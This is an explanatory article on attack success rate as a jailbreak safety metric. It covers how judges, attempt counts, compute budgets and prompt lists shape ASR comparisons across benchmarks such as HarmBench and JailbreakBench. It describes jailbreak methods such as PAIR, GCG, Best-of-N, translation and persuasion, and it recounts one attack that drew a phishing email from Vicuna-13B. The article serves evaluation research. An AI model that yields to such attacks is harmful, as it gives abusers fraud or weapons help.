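# Attack success rate as a safety metric: how generative AI systems are ranked by it, and what safeguards do to the comparison

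## What attack success rate measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks on a generative AI system, such as a chatbot or coding agent, that draw forbidden output from it. Forbidden output is whatever the system's developer has decided it should not produce, for example a phishing email or help with a chemical weapon. Testers call the work of mounting such attacks red teaming. Researchers use ASR to compare both defences, where lower is better, and attacks, where higher is better. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported an ASR. The next most common measure, a score for how harmful a response is, appeared in 21.

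### One attack, from request to verdict

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public test set with a leaderboard, includes the full record of one attack on Vicuna-13B, a chatbot model that anyone can download. The attacker's goal was a phishing email that would trick people into giving up their login details. A plain request for this email is the base prompt, and developers train their models to refuse such requests. The attacker instead used PAIR, an automated method in which a second language model reworks requests, to present the task as security research. Such a rewording is a jailbreak. Vicuna replied with an email whose subject line urged the reader to update an account. A judge compared the reply with the original goal and marked the attack as a success.

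The judge may be a person, a rule (for instance, a search for stock phrases of refusal) or another model. Chao and colleagues write the attacker's task as a search for a prompt $P$ such that

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P),\, G) = \text{True},$$

where $\text{LLM}(P)$ is the model's response to the prompt and $G$ is the goal. The goal appears in the formula separately from the prompt for a good reason. A model can comply with a reworded request and still produce nothing that serves the original purpose, and the verdict concerns the original purpose.

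One verdict is a yes or a no. To get a rate, a tester runs the attack on a whole list of base prompts and counts. With one attempt per base prompt, the formula is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{base prompts for which the attack succeeded}}{\text{base prompts tried}}.$$

Wan and colleagues ran an automated attack called GCG on two of Meta's models, using the same 520 base prompts for each. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses by hand, following a written guideline. By these labels, the attack succeeded on 22 prompts against Llama-2-7B-chat and 26 against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving ASRs of 4.2% and 5.0%. A difference of only four prompts makes the older model look slightly safer. A significance test gave a p-value of 0.66, so a gap of this size would be quite ordinary between two equally vulnerable models.

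Definitions vary in what goes under the line. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, another shared test set, define the rate for a single harmful behaviour $y$, a red-teaming method $g$ and a target model $f$:

$$\text{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big).$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the test cases that the method generates for that behaviour, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's response, cut off after $T$ tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes), and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. This ASR is the share of attacks that succeed, but many published ASRs are the share of goals achieved, which can be very different. For example, if an attacker tries ten rewordings of each of 100 base prompts, and exactly one rewording succeeds for each of 30 prompts and none for the rest, the attacker has succeeded with 3%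 of the attacks and 30% of the goals.

### Models and systems

The target of an attack may be a model or a system. A generative model is a trained network, defined by its parameters, or "weights". A system is what a user interacts with, and consists of the model, the operator's standing instructions, the settings that control how the model generates text, and any filters around it. Mazeika and colleagues likewise distinguish model-level defences, which change the model itself, from system-level defences, which leave it unchanged and add something outside it.

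Refusal training is a model-level defence in which the developer continues a model's training on examples or human preferences until it tends to decline harmful requests. A safeguard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a separate model that screens requests, responses or both, and can block them. A test can target the generative model alone (a bare model) or the generative model with its safeguard models and other filters running (a safeguarded system).

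One set of weights can therefore have several ASRs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on pre-release tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes two products with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November 2026 versions.

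Sometimes the model named on the product does not write the answer. When some of Fable 5.1's filters trigger, the system can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of the runs on a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works. The published ASR covers both models' runs. Combining them made little difference here, because attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that went to the older model and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

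### From examples of failure to a headline number

Early red teaming of language models mostly looked for examples of harmful outputs. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, collected 38,961 attacks and released them for others to study. The outputs it found ranged from offensive language to subtler, nonviolent unethical content. The paper also measured how hard models were to attack, comparing three sizes and four types. Only the models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew.

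Manual testing can cover only a small part of what a general-purpose model might do, so researchers turned to attacks that a program could generate. In 2023 Zou and colleagues published the GCG attack together with AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful behaviours that is the most common test set in the papers Wan and colleagues reviewed. Results were still nearly impossible to compare across papers. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. One neglected setting was the number of tokens the target model generated before its response was judged. Changing this number alone could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges then in use.

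HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from early 2024, were attempts to set these choices in advance. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, a fixed response length and its own classifiers. It tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found no attack or defence that worked uniformly well. It also found that robustness did not depend on model size. Both this finding and the 2022 result can hold, despite the apparent conflict, because the earlier trend came from manual attacks on one developer's models, while HarmBench used automated attacks on models from many developers. JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. Its public leaderboard lists attacks and defences by success rate.

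By 2026 the rate had become a prominent measure of the safety of commercial systems. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that organises public red-teaming competitions, lists 54 models by the chance that a single attempt gets past their safeguards. On its chemical weapons test, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Developers also make such comparisons. Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts at prompt injection had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% for the strongest competing model in the test, and concluded that its models were substantially more robust than their rivals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety ranking in December. The ranking combines the refusal rate on harmful requests, which is roughly 100% minus the ASR, with the rate at which models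 answer harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first.

### The true rate behind the number

Anyone who chooses between two systems by their attack success rates assumes that the rates hold beyond the prompts tested. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ask when that assumption is justified. Their answer draws on statistics and on measurement theory from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure concepts as hard to define as "safety".

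They start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. These figures are indisputable as a description of those patients. Saying that the treatment would help other patients is an inference, which requires a defined population and at least a test of statistical significance. Calling the treatment "superior" goes further and is an evaluation, because it assumes that three-year survival is the right measure and that side effects or cost do not change the conclusion. The same issues arise when one jailbreak has an ASR of 65% and a rival has 40%, or when one system has an ASR of 1.4% and another has 5.7%.

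On this account an ASR is an estimate. What it estimates is a true rate (statisticians say "estimand"), and the true rate exists only once somebody has specified a threat model. In computer security a threat model states who attacks, with what access and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues give it three parts:

- a success criterion $s$, which says exactly which responses count as undesirable for a given base prompt;
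- a distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$, which says what attackers want and how often they want it;
- conditions $\mathcal{C}$, which cover the attacker's information, resources and constraints.

Take an attacker with an ordinary account on a chat service who wants material for online fraud and sends one message per goal. Success means text that a criminal could use as it stands. For that attacker the true rate is a definite probability:

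$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, s(L(P');\, P) = 1 \,\big].$$

In words: draw a goal $P$ at random from everything such attackers want, turn it into a jailbreak $P'$ in the permitted way, send it to the system $L$, and ask how likely the response is to meet the criterion. No tester can observe this directly. The ASR puts a finite list of $n$ base prompts in place of the distribution of goals, and a fallible judge $J$ in place of the criterion:

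$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(P'_i);\, P_i).$$

A model therefore has no single ASR. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists five things the observed rate depends on: the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate, even if the model stays the same.

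A threat model can also be precise and still useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without mistakes, but the resulting rate would have no bearing on safety. They distinguish this fault, a gap between the concept and its definition, from error in measuring what the definition picks out. Most jailbreak studies use a far more sensible definition, equating safety with refusing harmful requests, but this is also a choice, and other researchers increasingly question it.

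### Two conditions for a comparison

From this framework Chouldechova and colleagues derive two conditions which, if both hold, are enough to make a comparison of ASRs meaningful.

Chouldechova and colleagues call the requirement that the true rates be comparable "conceptual coherence". The trial would fail this requirement if the researchers had reported two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one. More patients are alive after two years than after three whatever they take, so the new treatment would have an advantage unrelated to how well it works. A bigger trial would only give a more precise estimate of a difference that doesn't show which treatment is better. A competent medical journal would reject the comparison, yet they find equivalents in well-cited jailbreak papers, for example where one method gets hundreds of attempts at each goal and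 the other gets one.

Two attack success rates can be coherently compared even if not everything behind them is identical. A developer might run one attack on one list of goals before and after adding a filter, with the same number of attempts and the same success criterion. Only the system has changed, so the difference between the two true rates is what the developer wants to know.

The other condition, measurement validity, is that each ASR must measure its own true rate well. Both stand-ins in the formula, the base prompts and the judge, can introduce errors. The prompts may be a poor sample of the goals in the threat model, or may not be harmful at all, and the judge may make more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's. Confidence intervals don't account for these errors. They describe the variation that comes from testing a limited number of prompts, and testing more prompts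 doesn't reduce a judge's consistent bias.

Kaur raises a different objection to relying on ASR, that a powerful attack can be a poor test. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and also against 90% of safe ones. Its failure against a new model is then no evidence of which group the model belongs to. If it succeeded against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign would shift the odds ninefold towards "safe". The objection applies most strongly to an ASR reported alone, because it gives only one of the two rates. When a tester runs the same attack on several systems, an attack that breaks all of them will at least be apparent from their nearly equal ASRs.

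### Red teaming that yields no rate

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to ASRs that somebody might want to compare. They note that much red teaming has another purpose, which is to prove that a failure can happen or to find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for. Testers with that aim go wherever the system looks weak, dropping goals that lead nowhere and making more attempts at those that look promising. Dividing their successes by their attempts would give a rate that mostly reflects how they searched, because they did not draw their goals from a fixed distribution.

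Their findings can still be strong evidence. Kaur compares a reproduced failure with a clean test as evidence about whether a system can produce some harmful output at all. If the procedure behind the failure gives a false alarm 5% of the time, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system has the capability by 20. A clean test barely changes those odds, because a sufficiently rare output would probably not appear in the test even if the system could produce it. Clean tests are also weak evidence about how often rare failures occur. A system that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of producing none in a 520-prompt test, the size of AdvBench. For a system with half that failure rate, the chance is 77%. By Kaur's calculation, an ASR of zero on such a test lowers the odds of the higher failure rate against the lower only to 0.77 times their previous value.

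## How the number of attempts changes the rate

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it fully on the next. Many attacks also change the wording of the prompt between attempts. A tester who tries each base prompt more than once therefore needs a rule for combining the verdicts into one.

The one-shot rate is the share of base prompts that succeed on a single attempt. The any-of-K rate is the share for which at least one of K attempts succeeds. The repeated-success rate is the share for which all K attempts succeed. The three rates are identical when K is 1. As K grows, the any-of-K rate can only rise and the repeated-success rate can only fall, even though the system stays the same.

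Papers report all of these as "attack success rate", and the labels don't always make clear which one was measured. The any-of-K rate is also called "ASR@K" and "Top-1 of K", but Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" can mean the success rate of the single best jailbreak template, applied to every base prompt. Many of the definitions they read were ambiguous, and the code released with the papers often left out the calculation.

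### From one prompt to a whole test

Suppose that every attempt on one base prompt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the other attempts. All K attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^K, \qquad \Pr(\text{all succeed}) = p^K.$$

With $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least one success is 5% after one attempt, 40% after ten and 92% after fifty.

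The published rate is an average over a test's many base prompts, each with its own $p$. In a hypothetical pair of systems, system A has $p = 0.05$ on every prompt, while system B has $p = 0.9$ on a tenth of the prompts and $p = 0$ on the rest.

| Attempts (K) | Any-of-K, A | Any-of-K, B | All K succeed, A | All K succeed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.9% | 0.25% | 8.1% |
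| 3 | 14.3% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 10.0% | about 0% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 10.0% | about 0% | 0.05% |

A is safer on one attempt, but from the third attempt on, B is safer by the any-of-K rate, and by the fiftieth the gap is very large. B's rate barely rises after the second attempt because by then attacks have succeeded on nearly all of its weak prompts, and they never succeed on the others.

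Using a system's one-shot rate as $p$ in the formula can overstate its any-of-K rate. For B, this would predict an any-of-50 rate of 99%, when the real figure is 10%. The curve $1-(1-p)^K$ flattens as $p$ rises, so for a given one-shot rate, the any-of-K rate is highest when all prompts are equally vulnerable and lowest when some prompts always succeed and the others never do. If the one-shot rate is $m$ and attempts are independent, the any-of-K rate therefore lies between $m$ and $1-(1-m)^K$.

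These limits are wide even for current systems. With fifty independent attempts per goal on Gray Swan's chemical weapons test, the attack success rate could be anywhere from 1.4% (the single-attempt rate) to 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 5.7% to 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Astra may well still have the lower rate after fifty attempts, but the single-attempt rates are not enough to show this.

### How vulnerability varies between prompts

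Real test sets fall between A and B. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines data from Best-of-N, an attack that keeps sending randomly altered versions of the same request. The attack was tested on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B models with 159 HarmBench prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially, as the formula requires. For most of the models, though, the success rate averaged over prompts rose far more slowly, with $-\log(\text{ASR})$ falling as a power of K.

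Prompts with a very small $p$ explain the difference. After many attempts the easy prompts have all succeeded, and any further rise depends on how many very hard ones remain. Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports this explanation. Every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no very hard prompts, and its rate rose faster than a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that the values of $p$ across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$, this gives

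$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The important parameter is $\alpha$, which is small when many prompts have a $p$ near zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the share of prompts still holding out by a factor of about 2.5.

Different attacks on the same model can have different values of $\alpha$, so their ranking may change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues observed this on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. An attack called ADV-LLM had a higher one-shot rate than random text changes, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of prompts and ADV-LLM on 75%.

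Running 1,000 attempts on every prompt takes a lot of compute, but testers can estimate the result from 100. The estimate is more accurate if they first fit the distribution of success rates across prompts than if they put each prompt's measured rate straight into the formula. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 1.7 percentage points with the fit and 12.0 without it. Using the measured rates directly assumes that a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts has a success rate of zero. But a prompt with $p = 0.002$ has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, and an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000. The fit applies only to one attack, one model, one judge and one list of prompts, so a tester who changes any of them has to fit it again.

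### One try against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attacks in which the number of attempts differed greatly. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced generation exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how a model samples its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the GCG attack, and concluded that their method was more effective.

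Their method sampled eight responses from each of 49 settings, making 392 responses per base prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. GCG refined its prompt over 500 steps but then sampled only one response from the target. So 0.89 was in effect an any-of-392 rate, and 0.31 was a one-shot rate. Given 392 independent tries, even a prompt with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. The comparison fails the requirement that the true rates be comparable, and it doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the intermediate prompts from its 500 steps.

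They then reran the experiment on the same 100 base prompts, drawing 49 responses from every setting to separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. As the temperature went up, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given try, but others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled in the one-shot average, but over 49 tries, many of the prompts with a small chance succeeded at least once.

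Repetition alone can therefore look like a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 jailbreaks on 160 base prompts, counting a success if any of about 50 tries worked. Their baseline, sending each plain prompt once, had an ASR of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain prompts 50 times each at a high temperature and got an any-of-50 rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak had scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others less than 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so little can be concluded from the gap between 0.83 and 0.88. Still, anyone who reports an any-of-50 rate for a new jailbreak should show that it beats 50 plain requests.

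Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates don't show how vulnerable current systems are. The same arithmetic applies to newer systems, though. If one has a 0.1% chance of failing on each try for every prompt, 392 independent tries produce an attack success rate of 32%.

### Equal numbers of calls

The simplest remedy is to give every attack the same number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 attacks, allowing each up to 100 target calls per base prompt. A target call is one response from the model under attack, and refusals, blocked responses and warm-up queries all count. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. The judge was Llama Guard 4.

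The order of the attacks depended heavily on the limit. These are the any-of-K rates for five of them on JailbreakBench, averaged over the five targets:

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
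| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

Among the eight attacks that could use all 100 calls, PAIR ranked last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. Best-of-N, which does not adjust its prompts based on the replies it gets, matched TAP's success rate at 30 calls and then exceeded it. On HarmBench, with Llama 3.1 8B as the only target, TAP's success rate was 60.5% after five calls and 91.5% after 100, compared with 43.5% and 96.0% for Best-of-N.

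He and colleagues checked two of the targets by resampling the HarmBench prompts 2,000 times. The curves kept their broad shape, but the confidence intervals of some attacks overlapped. The check does not cover variation from rerunning an attack or changing the judge. A gap like the one between Best-of-N and Rainbow Teaming at 100 calls is too small to support a ranking.

PAIR's figures also show where the formula fails. If its attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 0.8% after one call could have grown to at most 3.9% after five. The measured rate was 29.8%. PAIR rewrites its request based on the target's last reply, so its later attempts are much better than its first. The upper limit calculated from the one-shot rate therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts this way, and only a test with an adaptive attack can measure how fast the risk grows.

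CodeAttack, another method in the study, has eight fixed templates. When the target's temperature is zero, resending a template should add nothing, so CodeAttack's success rate stops rising after eight calls. By then it had reached an average of 90.7% on HarmBench, higher than all but one of the other attacks reached with 100 calls.

Giving two systems the same number of calls makes the comparison fairer, but which one looks safer can still depend on the attack. With 100 calls on HarmBench, Best-of-N succeeded on 71.0% of prompts against gpt-oss-120b and 54.5% against GPT-4o. TAP, also with 100 calls, succeeded on 22.5% against gpt-oss-120b and 85.0% against GPT-4o. In a test with 20 calls, the ranking of two newer models also reversed between attacks. Best-of-N reached 7% on GPT-5 and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while ReCode, a new attack from He and colleagues, reached 85% and 46%.

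### When attempts differ in cost

Counting only calls to the target leaves out the work an attacker does between them. To succeed on 60% of the JailbreakBench prompts against Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed only one call to the target, but an average of 17.5 calls to the attacker's own language model. PAIR needed 13 calls to the target and about seven to the attacker's model, so which attack is more efficient depends on which calls are more limited.

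*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation. It borrows from computer security, where engineers rate a lock or cipher by the work needed to break it. Attackers have limited budgets and will give up on a target that costs more to break than it is worth, so defenders can deter attacks they can't prevent by making them unprofitable. On this view, a model that complies at once and a model that complies on the tenth attempt shouldn't both score 100%.

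One study estimates the computation for a single model run as $2NL$ operations, where $N$ is the model's number of parameters and $L$ is the number of tokens it processes. The computation an attack has used so far is the sum over all runs of the target, the attacker's model and the judge. Plotting the share of prompts broken against this total gives a curve, and a useful summary of it is the computation needed to break half the prompts. The study tested small open-weights models with three attacks on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, allowing up to ten attempts and repeating each test with ten random seeds.

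The attacks required very different amounts of computation. Each step of GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times, while each step of JailBroken, which puts the request into a ready-made template, runs it once. Against Tulu3-Base, a model without safety training, every attack eventually succeeded on every prompt, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as JailBroken to succeed on half of the prompts.

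The comparison most relevant to choosing a system is between Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training. With ten attempts, JailBroken succeeded on 86% of prompts against the original and 83% against the safety-trained version, and breaking half the prompts took about 16% more computation on the latter. Safety training helped more under PAIR, where the rates after ten attempts were 98% and 75%. At the smallest budgets, however, the original was more robust, so the two curves cross, much as those of Systems A and B do. GCG was more successful against the safety-trained version, at 67% compared with 36% for the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the extra training covered attacks in natural language but missed the odd strings of characters that GCG produces.

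That comparison works well because the two models are the same size. The measure has a serious flaw when models differ in size, because a larger model takes more computation to run whether or not it resists the attack. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break half the prompts on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion one. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of the increase comes from running it. The success rate after ten attempts fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one, which is better evidence that the larger model resisted GCG more.

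He and colleagues also object that outsiders usually can't calculate how much computation a closed commercial model uses, and that two attacks that use the same amount can expose the attacker to very different risks of detection. When the target is a hosted service, the provider runs the model, and the attacker is limited by bills, rate limits and account suspensions. The number of calls to the target tracks these limits more closely than computation does, although money or expert time may matter more to some attackers. Computation is the better unit when attackers run an open-weights model on their own machines.

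### Requiring success more than once

An any-of-K rate counts a jailbreak that works once in fifty tries as a full success. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue in *The Great Pretender* that this makes unreliable jailbreaks look stronger than they are. They count a jailbreak as successful only if a set number of consecutive verdicts are all "harmful". They applied this rule to four attacks, including Best-of-N, PAIR and TAP, on five open-weights models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used base prompts from JailbreakBench and two versions of Llama Guard 3 as judges.

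Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR in all 11 combinations tested. The paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 30 percentage points, but the drops in the detailed results range from 12 to 24. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks kept the same order, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

The drop in ASR came from judges that returned different verdicts on borderline responses, not from target models that gave in on one attempt and refused on the next. The judges were also language models, and their verdicts were partly random. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the drop vanished, and ten verdicts gave the same ASR as one. At the highest judge temperature in the study, the Crescendo attack had a ten-verdict rate of 32%, compared with 86% at temperature zero. The study is strong evidence that evaluators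 should fix and report the judge's settings, but much weaker evidence about how often a real attacker would need to repeat a jailbreak.

A judge's false positives inflate an any-of-K rate, because every extra attempt is another chance for one. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successes would, over 100 independent attempts per goal, count 63% of the goals as achieved even if the system never failed. A judge's errors on similar responses are probably correlated, which would reduce this figure, but a judge that is good enough for a one-shot rate may still be useless at K = 100.

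Attackers can also select jailbreaks for reliability. When Monteuuis and colleagues made the attack keep only jailbreaks that had passed ten verdicts in a row, the later ten-verdict rate rose by 12 to 30 points. Best-of-N rates from two papers could differ by this much because of an unreported setting.

### Which number of attempts suits which attacker

The one-shot rate is close to the right measure for a casual user, who asks once and perhaps rewords the request after a refusal. It also suits an operator who wants to know how much harmful output a service produces in total. If casual users send 100,000 harmful requests and the one-shot rate for such requests is 1%, the operator should expect about 1,000 harmful answers, even if some prompts succeed more often than others. System A, with a one-shot rate of 5%, is better than System B on this measure.

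An any-of-K rate is the right kind of measure for a persistent attacker, who has one goal and keeps trying. K should perhaps be in the tens, and the test should include attacks that adapt to refusals, since people do. Anthropic's prompt-injection results for 15 attempts are closer to this case than a single-attempt leaderboard is. He and colleagues point out that hosted services have quotas, warnings and account suspensions, which may stop an attacker long before the hundredth call. Most tests switch these measures off or never trigger them, so their results may overstate what one person with one account could achieve.

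An automated attacker can send thousands of requests in parallel, so Feng and colleagues argue that the success rate over many attempts measures real risk more faithfully than the one-shot rate. The argument is convincing for open-weight models, where no provider counts the calls and only time and computing power limit the attacker. For a hosted service, its strength depends on whether the attacker can spread the requests over enough accounts to avoid detection. A tester who reports an any-of-1,000 rate for such a service should explain how the attacker would get 1,000 tries.

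Any-of-K rates also assume that the attacker can recognise the one useful response among many failures, which is easy for some goals. In the reruns on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that having a separate scoring model, instead of the judge, choose the response lowered the rate only modestly. But that scoring model was trained the same way as the judge, so close agreement was likely. A novice who wants instructions for making a dangerous chemical but can't tell a correct procedure from a plausible wrong one gains much less from fifty different answers.

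Repeated success matters most to someone who passes a jailbreak on to others, each of whom may use it only once. It also matters for a task with several steps that must all work. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five will succeed only 59% of the time, unless the attacker can retry failed steps.

Because the same system may face all of these attackers, a curve of the any-of-K rate against K is far more useful than the rate at a single K. A system whose curve stays below another's is safer against that attack at every K. If the curves cross, as those of Systems A and B do between the second and third attempts, a buyer has to decide how many attempts the likely attackers will get.

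## How test prompts and judges decide what counts as success

Chu and colleagues meant their 160 base prompts to represent requests that major AI providers forbid, with ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of violation. But even the plain prompts were counted as successes 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time against Vicuna 7B. In categories such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

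Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that rates this high don't necessarily mean the models were very unsafe, because many of the prompts ask for nothing that the providers' policies prohibit. For instance, one adult-content prompt asks how adult content creators manage their online presence.

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked all ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. It banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. Answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Most of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write a set of policy proposals for a candidate, without naming the candidate or the policies. Llama 3 answered some of these by asking for more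 details. It refused the one clear violation, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban, a conclusion that Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading.

The judge usually assumes that the base prompt is harmful and checks only whether the response fulfils it, so answering a harmless question can count as a safety failure. Suppose that 30 of a test's 100 prompts are harmless. A model that refuses the 70 harmful prompts and answers the rest has an ASR of 30%, while a model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0%. The second model looks safer only because it also refuses the harmless prompts.

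### Choosing better prompts

Newer test sets screen their prompts more carefully. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, started from about 12,000 prompts for its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). It sent them to 12 systems and kept the prompts that drew at least two unsafe responses, a sign that they could elicit something harmful. From these it shortlisted the prompts that most systems had handled safely, and two reviewers then picked 24 for each of 11 hazards. But the benchmark's own automated judge classified the responses as safe or unsafe, so its mistakes could let harmless prompts onto the shortlist.

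Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) relied more on outside experts in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. For 180 technical requests about weapons and cyberattacks, two experts rated whether each request made scientific sense, whether its harm went beyond ordinary dual use, and whether an attacker could make it sound benign without changing its substance. If a request is harmful only because of the intent it states, an attacker can leave that intent out.

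The experts disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial or educational uses. As a further check, the researchers sent the prompts without a jailbreak, and the target models refused almost all of the ones about chemistry and explosives. Models also refuse harmless prompts, so this doesn't prove that these were harmful, but Chu and colleagues' prompts would have failed the same check.

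A list can contain only harmful prompts and still be a poor sample of what attackers want. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used a 50-prompt subset of AdvBench that earlier researchers had put together to avoid near-duplicates. The subset still has three requests about breaking into government databases and three about making bombs or other explosives. Those two goals make up 12% of the score, although nobody has shown that attackers ask for them that often.

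### What different judges get wrong

The simplest judge is a word-matching rule, which counts a response as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled or compared. A language model can also judge responses by following written instructions. Nguyen and colleagues applied all three kinds of judge to eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B. The table gives average ASRs across the three models.

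| Attack | Word matching | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first under word matching and the classifier, and last under the language model. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that a scoring model had selected for the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A word-matching judge counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives the attacker nothing useful.

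Word matching can also miss real successes, because a model may apologise and then comply. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a version of PAP had an ASR of zero on every model when scored by word matching. With another judge, its ASR was as high as 43%, even on GPT models.

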